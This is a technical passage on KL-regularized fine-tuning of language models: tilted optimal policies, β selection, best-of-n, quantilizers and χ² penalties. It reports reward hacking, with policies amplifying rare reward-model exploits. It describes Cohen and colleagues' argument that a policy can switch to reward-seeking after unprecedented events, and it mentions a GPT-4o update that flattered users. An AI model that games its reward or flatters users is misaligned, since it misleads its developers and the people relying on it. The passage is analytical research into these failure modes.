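The optimal tilted policy depends on the KL coefficient β. As β decreases from very large values toward zero, the policy shifts from imitating the reference policy to maximizing reward. The earlier example with four outputs, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, illustrates this shift.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference |
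|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 36% | 18% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 26% | 36% | 29% | 9% | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 19% | 42% | 34% | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 14% | 85% | 2.84 | 3.81 |
| near zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 4.61 |

When β is very large, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 for every output, so the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the best output's weight relative to any worse output, exp(reward gap/β), grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1.

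If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their reference proportions. Suppose D were two equally good phrasings with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 percent. The limiting policy would produce them 80 and 20 percent of the time. With β at exactly zero, any split between them would be optimal, but even a tiny penalty fixes the ratio at 4 to 1. Dymetman shows that the limiting policy's divergence is the logarithm of one over the combined reference probability of the top-scoring outputs. For D, whose reference probability is 1 percent, that is log 100, or 4.61 nats. If the reference policy produced the best answer once in a million attempts, always giving that answer would mean a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

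How small β must be depends on the gaps between rewards. D becomes more likely than C when β falls below 1/log 9, or about 0.46. For an answer a million times rarer than another, the threshold is 0.07 if its reward is higher by 1, and 0.0007 if its reward is higher by only 0.01. A learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, but when the difference is much smaller than β, their relative probability under the optimal policy is almost what it would be if the scores were equal.

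### How reward rises as β falls

The calculation is simpler with t = 1/β, which is zero at the reference policy and grows as the penalty weakens. The logarithm of the tilted policy is

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + t·r(y) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to t is the tilted policy's expected reward, E[r], so the log-probability of each output y changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. As t increases, an output gains probability while its reward is above the expected reward, and loses probability once the expected reward exceeds it. In the table, B gains probability until the expected reward passes 1, and C gains until it passes 2.

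Multiplying each output's rate of change by its probability and its reward, then adding up, gives

dE[r]/dt = Σ π*(y) r(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Var(r)

Expected reward thus rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. A variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the optimal policy's expected reward, and raises it unless all outputs have the same reward. In the example, the variance is 0.49 at the reference policy, 0.86 when β is 1 and 0.15 when β is 0.25. At β = 0.25, D already has most of the probability, so lowering β further can add little expected reward.

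### The best attainable trade-off

Each tilted policy is an I-projection, so it has the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy with the same expected reward and, by the same argument, the highest expected reward of any policy with the same divergence. Plotting expected reward against KL for every β therefore traces a frontier that no policy lies above.

The slope of this frontier is β. As t increases, expected reward grows at a rate of Var(r), and the divergence KL(π*‖π_ref) = t·E[r] − log Z grows at a rate of t·Var(r). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1/t, which equals β. A small increase in divergence therefore raises expected reward at a rate of 1 per nat when β is 1, and 0.25 per nat when β is 0.25. Using a single β across many prompts equalizes this rate, so the optimal policy diverges most on prompts where divergence brings the most reward.

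Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the height of the frontier:

gain in expected reward = β · [ KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ]

If we average log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z under each of the two policies and subtract, we find that the gain in expected reward from π_ref to π* equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.38 and 0.31, so the gain is 0.69.

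They also show how to estimate the frontier before any training by sampling responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more. A reweighted set of n samples can't show a divergence above log n, so with 10,000 samples the estimated frontier ends at 9.2 nats.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already compared trained policies with an optimum estimated this way, using a language model with 124 million parameters as the policy and a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. After 2 million training episodes, PPO was well below the frontier, but longer training closed most of the gap. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found PPO and GRPO far below the frontier at every level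 of divergence they tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. They suspect a structural limitation of these algorithms, but the older result suggests that insufficient training may explain part of the shortfall.

### Normally distributed rewards

The frontier has a simple form if rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the bell curve by exp(r/β):

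exp( −(r − m)²/(2σ²) ) · exp( r/β ) ∝ exp( −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) )

The result is the same bell curve, moved up by σ²/β. Because the tilt depends on an output only through its reward, the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two curves. For normal distributions with equal variance, this is the squared shift divided by 2σ²:

gain = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

gain = σ √(2·KL)

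Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. With σ = 1, a β of 0.5 gives a gain of 2 and a divergence of 2 nats, while a β of 0.1 gives a gain of 10 and a divergence of 50 nats. The second result is fragile because it assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution out to ten standard deviations above the mean. The reference policy would produce an output with a reward that high only about once in 10²³ samples, so the assumption can't be checked by sampling.

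The 2022 RLHF experiments showed the same square-root pattern, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. But the Gaussian formula describes how the optimum changes with β, while each experiment was a single run at β = 0.001. With σ = 1, the formula puts the optimum for that β at a KL divergence of 500,000 nats. The runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so they can't have come close to the optimum.

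For almost any smooth change near the reference policy, expected reward changes in proportion to √KL. This is because a small step changes expected reward in proportion to its size, but changes KL in proportion to its square, since KL has zero slope at its minimum. Near the reference policy, the tilted policies gain σ√2 in expected reward per unit of √KL, whatever the distribution of rewards, and other policies gain less.

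Farther from the reference policy, the growth in reward depends on the reward distribution. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the square-root law is an upper bound if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under some normal distribution. With heavier tails, reward can grow much faster. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of 10 − log 11, or 7.6 nats, compared with 50 for a normal distribution. The square-root scaling is exact for normal rewards and accurate for small departures from the reference policy. The exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which they say disproves the scaling, shows only that it isn't universal.

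### Choosing β in practice

In the Gaussian case, the divergence depends only on the ratio of σ to β. A β of 0.1 gives a divergence of 50 nats when σ is 1 but only 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The mean doesn't affect the optimum, but fixing the variance makes β more comparable between reward models, though not fully, because the shape of the reward distribution still differs and the spread of rewards still varies from prompt to prompt.

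The effect of β also depends on the reference policy. Dymetman calculates the β that gives a 90 percent success rate when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10 percent of the time, 0.45 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90 percent of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it.

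Ziegler and colleagues had a further problem, which was that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The objective has only one optimum, so this variation came from training. Their solution was to choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during the run:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

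new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats. If the current divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence is 5.4, β falls by 1 percent. Because of the limit, β needs at least 35 updates to double, so the penalty doesn't change abruptly.

The controller uses a target KL divergence instead of a fixed penalty β per nat. Among policies whose divergence is at most the target, the one with the highest expected reward is still a tilted policy, with β chosen so that its divergence equals the target. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this β is σ/√(2·KL), so a target of 10 nats corresponds to a β of 0.22 when σ is 1. The controller measures only the divergence, so a policy that reaches the target may not have the highest expected reward possible at that divergence.

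Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats when training for positive sentiment. People judged only the style of these texts, so the KL penalty had to keep them coherent and on topic. The target therefore determined both how closely the model followed the reward and how much coherence it could give up for style.

Developers can also change β after training. If π_β is the optimum for one value of β, then

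π_ref(y) · ( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) )^k ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

which is the optimum for β/k. With k between 0 and 1, this moves the policy back towards the reference policy, and with k above 1 it moves the policy further away. The formula applies to whole outputs, whose probabilities are impractical to renormalize. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates a 2024 result by Liu and colleagues that approximates it one token at a time, by taking a weighted average of the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. The trained model's logits have weight k and the reference model's have weight 1 − k. The paper uses the approximation to adjust β for each training example, without having to train a separate model for every value.

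In the earlier two-token example, averaging logits is much more accurate for weakening a trained policy's tilt than for strengthening it. The reward was 3 for ending in c, and the reference policy was more likely to produce c after b than after a. The reference policy began with b 10 percent of the time, and the optimum for β = 1 did so 32 percent of the time. Averaging the logits with k = 0.5 gives 19 percent, close to the exact 20 percent for β = 2. With k = 2 it gives 67 percent, but the exact figure for β = 0.5 is only 40 percent. At a small β, the optimal policy almost always produces c after either first token, so beginning with b has little further advantage. Averaging logits still amplifies the β = 1 policy's shift toward b.

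### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy and continue training with the same β. Each round that reaches its optimum adds another full update, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

This is the optimum for a coefficient of β/k with the original reference policy. For example, five rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. With enough resets, the optimum approaches reward maximization even if β is large in every round. The penalty can therefore tie the policy to the original model much less closely than a reader would infer from the reported β.

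Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the route matters in practice. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with one large reward model standing in for the true preferences. They trained a smaller reward model on the large one's judgments, used the smaller one to supply the reward during training, and then judged the resulting summaries with the large one.

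A run with β at 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps obtained about as much reward from the smaller model by step 1,200 as a run with β fixed at 0.06, much as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward. None of the fixed coefficients tested matched the resets. A schedule that kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to β/2, β/3 and so on beat a fixed β but did not match the resets either. The optimum in each round is the same with the schedule as with resets, so the advantage of resets came from how the policy moved during training.

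Ackermann and colleagues think that training long between resets leads to flatter regions, where small changes in the model's weights barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. The next round then starts in such a region and stays near it, although the schedule doesn't ensure this. The reward model's accuracy did improve late in each round, as the gradient shrank.

Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62 to 78 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54 to 70 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was above 80 percent with or without them. Results were mixed on AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions. An ordinary KL penalty did slightly better than resets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly better for a 3-billion-parameter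 one, by 53 percent to 49 percent. Resets can evidently help when the reward is imperfect, but they don't do so reliably.

### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling increases reward without training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. When n is 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy. As n grows, the outputs approach the highest-reward responses, as the optimal policy's outputs do when β falls.

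To calculate the divergence, let u be the share of reference samples that a response outscores. If ties are negligible, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns a given response only if the other n − 1 score lower, so it multiplies the response's probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the returned responses gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

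The formula gives an upper bound when outputs tie or when individual outputs have substantial probability. In the four-output example, best-of-4 produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 13, 53, 30 and 4 percent. Its divergence is 0.52, while the formula gives 0.64.

The divergence grows very slowly with n. Best-of-16 reaches at most 1.8 nats and best-of-10,000 at most 8.2. Matching the 10-nat target of Ziegler and colleagues would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

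However, best-of-n achieves close to the highest reward possible for its divergence. With normally distributed rewards, it achieves 92 percent of the gain on the frontier when n is 16 and 95 percent when n is 10,000. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier throughout, while PPO and GRPO were far below it. The agreement between best-of-n and the frontier is better evidence at smaller divergences, because at the largest ones it is partly a result of how they estimated the frontier. They used 10,000 samples per prompt, and when β is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the best of those samples, which is what best-of-10,000 would return.

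Unlike the tilted policy, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them. It also can't multiply any output's probability by more than n.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing reward, has a stricter limit. It samples from the reference policy restricted to the top fraction q of outputs by reward. When q is 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it maximizes reward. It multiplies the probability of each output in the top fraction by 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q). The table compares the three methods at a divergence of 1.84 nats, for normally distributed rewards with σ = 1.

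| Method | Setting | Gain in expected reward | Largest increase in any output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | β = 0.52 | 1.92 | no fixed limit |
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 1.77 | 16 times |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.16 | 1.52 | 6.3 times |

The tilted policy has the highest expected reward for a given average log-ratio to the reference policy, while the quantilizer has the highest expected reward when the ratio for every output must stay below a given limit. The choice between them depends on whether the main risk comes from average outputs or rare ones. Suppose the reference policy produces some harmful output once in ten million responses, and a mistake in the reward places that output five standard deviations above the mean. The quantilizer produces it about once in 1.6 million responses, and best-of-16 at most once in 625,000. The tilted policy produces it about once in 4,300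 responses, or about 2,300 times as often as the reference policy.

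## What the optimum does with a flawed reward

The harmful output in that last example became common because the reward overrated it. To study such mistakes, write the measured reward as r = v + e, where v is the true value of an output and e is the error. The tilted policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( v(y)/β ) · exp( e(y)/β ) / Z

Overestimating an output's reward by some amount raises its probability exactly as much as an equal increase in true value does. The KL penalty can't separate error from true value because it depends only on the policy and the reference policy.

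Suppose the reference policy produces ordinary answers 89.9 percent of the time, good answers 10 percent and exploits 0.1 percent. Their measured rewards are 0, 2 and 4, but their true values are 0, 2 and −2.

| β | Exploits | Measured reward | True value | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
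| 0.5 | 32% | 2.45 | 0.53 | 2.66 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3.93 | −1.87 | 6.61 |

True value peaks when β is about 0.7 and then falls, while measured reward keeps rising. Every row is an exact optimum, so the fall comes from the objective rather than from training. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, points out that if the reference policy produces two outputs equally often and the reward ranks them wrongly, the optimum produces the worse one more often.

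### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized a policy against those. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

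best-of-n: gain = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of n up to 1,000 and found that it still fit up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

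Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so the decline in its gold score must come from the reward. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the target is flawed and the policy doesn't fully reach it. These runs needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, yet their gold score peaked higher when compared at equal measured reward, so falling short of a flawed target isn't always harmful.

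Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one gave the policy more measured reward at a given divergence but no detectable gain in gold reward, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. This fits the theory, since the tilted policy has the highest measured reward for its divergence, but that does not guarantee a higher true value. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

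*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the KL penalty than without it. When the reward model was designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, the penalty was no longer needed, and the unpenalized policy did better despite moving far from the reference policy.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users wrote, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down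 ratings. The update did well in offline tests and trial users preferred it, although some expert testers had said that it felt off.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a policy that chooses among responses whose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, and ignoring that only some of the compared responses suit a given prompt, they prove that

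gain in true value ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2M) } )

The first limit is the Gaussian frontier from the previous section. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most the policy can do is find the best of them. Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 only raises this limit from 4.2σ to 5.2σ and justifies 4.6 more nats of divergence.

In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas real reward models generalize. The predicted shape still explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold reward in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

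### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

With some kinds of error, true value still rises. Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The tilt raises expected value by 1/β and expected error by 4/β. Four-fifths of the apparent improvement is error, but true value still grows without limit as β approaches 0.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes this result. If the error e and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimum's expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because error and true value are independent, the average of exp(e/β) is the same at every level of true value, so it cancels when we normalize. The distribution of true value is then the same as if the reward had no error.

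A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. An exponential distribution is light-tailed by that definition, but it makes Z infinite when β is small. The theorem therefore needs tails thinner than exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

When the reward error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very large measured reward while almost always behaving like the reference policy. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could raise the combined probability of all outputs with error above t to 10/t, while keeping the relative probabilities within this group and among all other outputs unchanged. The average error in the group is 1.5t, so this change adds about 15 to the expected reward whatever t is.

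| t | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in measured reward | KL | Largest possible gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, which limits its gain to √(2·KL). The divergence is roughly the group's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability was raised. It vanishes as t grows because the new probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm grows much more slowly. If the group's probability is raised to 1/t^0.8 instead, the divergence still vanishes, but the average reward grows without limit. When t is 10¹⁰, the average reward rises by 150 for a divergence of about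 half a millionth of a nat.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, in which case true value might also rise. With heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so there is no optimal policy.

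Real models have finitely many outputs, so an optimum exists, but it can be worse than the construction. Suppose one output has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and a reward that is too high by a million, while all other rewards are of ordinary size. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces that output almost every time. With a KL target of 10 nats, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, the best policy produces it about a quarter of the time. The matching β is about 25,000, which is large enough to keep the other outputs in almost the same proportions as under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues expected a cap on divergence to leave true value near its starting level, and it does here, apart from the effect of the faulty output itself.

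A related theorem covers policies that keep only outputs above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer still limits how much more likely any single output can become.

The favorable theorem depends heavily on the error being independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of value. In one of their examples, value has standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when value is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from outputs of middling value with large positive errors, so average value no longer grows without limit as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues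 state that it returns to 0, but it approaches 1, because high scores are still more likely near the upper end of that range.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. These samples provide little evidence about the extremes, because the dangerous outputs in the table have reference probabilities of one in a million or less.

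They therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the model by 13.35 nats. This would raise expected reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could keep the best one in 630,000 ordinary outputs and raise expected reward far more. A stronger search might still find worse faults, and rewards from open-ended tasks, such as trading profits, may have heavier tails.

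If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the curves of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the error and the true reward are dependent, since outputs with large errors may also have features that people dislike, like the exploit in the first table. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Penalizing χ² divergence

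Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that measured reward and true value have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Their guarantee replaces KL with the χ² divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

For single responses, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_r under the reference policy, they prove that

(gain in v)/σ_v ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in r)/σ_r − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

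The proof starts by writing measured reward, in units of standard deviations, as ρ times true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible gain from the gain in measured reward and dividing by ρ gives the result.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy raises measured reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true value must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so true value may have fallen. The result requires only finite variances, not independence or light tails. It also shows why χ² detects the problem in the heavy-tail table's construction. There, χ² is about 100t and rises from 10,000 to 100 million as KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003.

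A χ² limit also changes the optimum. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy under this limit multiplies each reference probability by how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and gives outputs below the threshold zero probability. In the example with exploits, a threshold of 0 gives 98 percent good answers and 2 percent exploits, for a true value of 1.92. The tilted policy's true value never exceeds 0.98. This example suits χ² because the exploit is rare, but a looser limit, with a threshold of 2, would still produce only exploits.

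Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL penalties in five environments. In RLHF, the median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs. For each penalty, the researchers chose the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't normally observe.

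The larger gains came from penalizing differences in how often the policy and the reference policy visit each situation, instead of comparing only their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues made this change because, in tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the usual KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Penalties on visited situations and actions gave −47,600 with χ² and −48,900 with KL. This advantage disappears for a single text response, where the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent.

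Common open reward models look light-tailed, so Zhang and colleagues tested heavy tails by raising the reward's magnitude to powers of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of outputs. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as divergence grew. Stricter members of the Rényi family of divergences, which includes a logarithmic form of χ², gave a steadier relationship between the optimized reward and the stronger model's score.

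Ackermann and colleagues instead propose penalizing the size of the policy gradient, to move the policy into flat regions. They think these regions explain why resets can help. The penalty doesn't correct the reward, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an idealized version of it can be zero while the policy still gives wrong answers.

### Closeness to an imitator

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that a small KL divergence from the reference policy makes exploits rare only if they are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy exploits the reward once in 1,000 outputs, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can do so at most about 4 percent of the time. But a policy within 10 nats can exploit the reward in every output, even if the reference policy does so only once in 22,000 outputs.

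*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that this is a serious problem when the reference policy is a predictive model of people we trust. Training the predictor makes KL(trusted‖predictor) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖predictor) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖trusted). Suppose the predictor matches the trusted people except that it gives a probability of 1 percent to an action they never take. Then KL(trusted‖predictor) is about 0.01 nats, and a policy that copies the predictor has no penalty, but KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite.

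Their argument has four premises:

- In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to actions that the trusted people would never take, because it has too little evidence to exclude them.
- A policy trained by reinforcement learning can find and amplify those actions.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, for instance "search for the actions with the highest reward".
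- A predictor that favors simple explanations is especially reluctant to exclude simple behavior.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For any program that imitates the people, another program imitates them until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large. Past data can't distinguish the two because they have made identical predictions so far.

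When the event occurs, the predictor therefore still gives the reward-seeking behavior a weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and a policy that switches to it has a total divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats. With 100 extra bits, this bound is 69 nats, however long the policy runs. More data about the trusted people barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher, Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because once the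 silence was established, Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing it added little divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policies 89 percent of the time, and to those of the 10-nat policies 85 percent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from real teachers.

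The experiment supports the claim that a policy can amplify simple behavior while incurring only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues note that it doesn't test the premise that reward-maximizing policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can compute, and a neural network may respond differently to unfamiliar situations.

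One remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the behavior of trusted people, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20, 5 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities usually sum to less than 100 percent, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help.

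If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. A policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. An earlier result by Cohen and other colleagues implies that the probability of asking for help tends to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator at the scale of a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to substitute a small collection of models because it might omit the correct one.

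## Right-or-wrong rewards: the reference policy conditioned on success

In RLVR, a checker gives an output a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. With only two rewards, the tilted policy has simple formulas that depend on the prompt only through the base success rate A, the probability that an output sampled from the reference policy passes. Here, "correct" means that an output passes, although a flawed checker can also pass wrong answers.

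### The optimal success rate

The tilt multiplies the reference probability of each correct output by exp(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged before rescaling. Correct outputs have a total reference probability of A, so

Z = 1 − A + A·exp(1/β)

p* = A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β))

where p* is the success rate of the optimal policy. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

p*/(1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · A/(1 − A)

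The optimum therefore adds 1/β to the log-odds of success on every prompt, easy or hard.

| β | A = 0.5 | A = 0.1 | A = 0.001 | A = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 94% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 96% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.9998% | 33% |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

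If A is 0 or 1, all outputs that the reference policy produces get the same reward, so the optimum is the reference policy.

Solving for β gives the coefficient that achieves a chosen success rate p:

β = 1 / [ log( p/(1 − p) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) ]

This calculation gives Dymetman's figures for a 90 percent target. The first logarithm is log 9, or 2.20. When A is 0.1, the second is also 2.20, so β is 1/4.39, or about 0.23. When A is 0.5, the second logarithm is zero and β is about 0.45. A developer can estimate A by running the checker on a batch of outputs from the reference policy. But A varies between prompts, so no single β gives the same success rate on all of them.

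Developers often regard a value of β as strong even when the optimal policy would almost never fail. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics using GRPO with a β of 0.04, which it describes as a strong penalty. This delayed training collapse but led to much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. At that β, on a training prompt where A is 0.1, the optimal policy would fail about once in eight billion attempts. The lower accuracy is therefore due to how training proceeds and how well its results generalize, rather than to the optimum of the objective.

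Since Z depends only on A and β, learning Z for a prompt also shows how hard that prompt is. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a second network to estimate Z, the normalizing constant. They use the policy from just before each update as the reference policy, so β log Z, computed from the learned Z, gives the current success rate. Its average error was below 0.004 in the run they examined. They use these estimates to pick prompts that the model solves about half the time, from which it learns the most per sample.

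### The conditioned policy

As β falls to zero, p* approaches 1 and the correct outputs keep their reference proportions. The limit is the conditioned policy, which is the reference policy restricted to correct outputs and rescaled:

π_c(y) = π_ref(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

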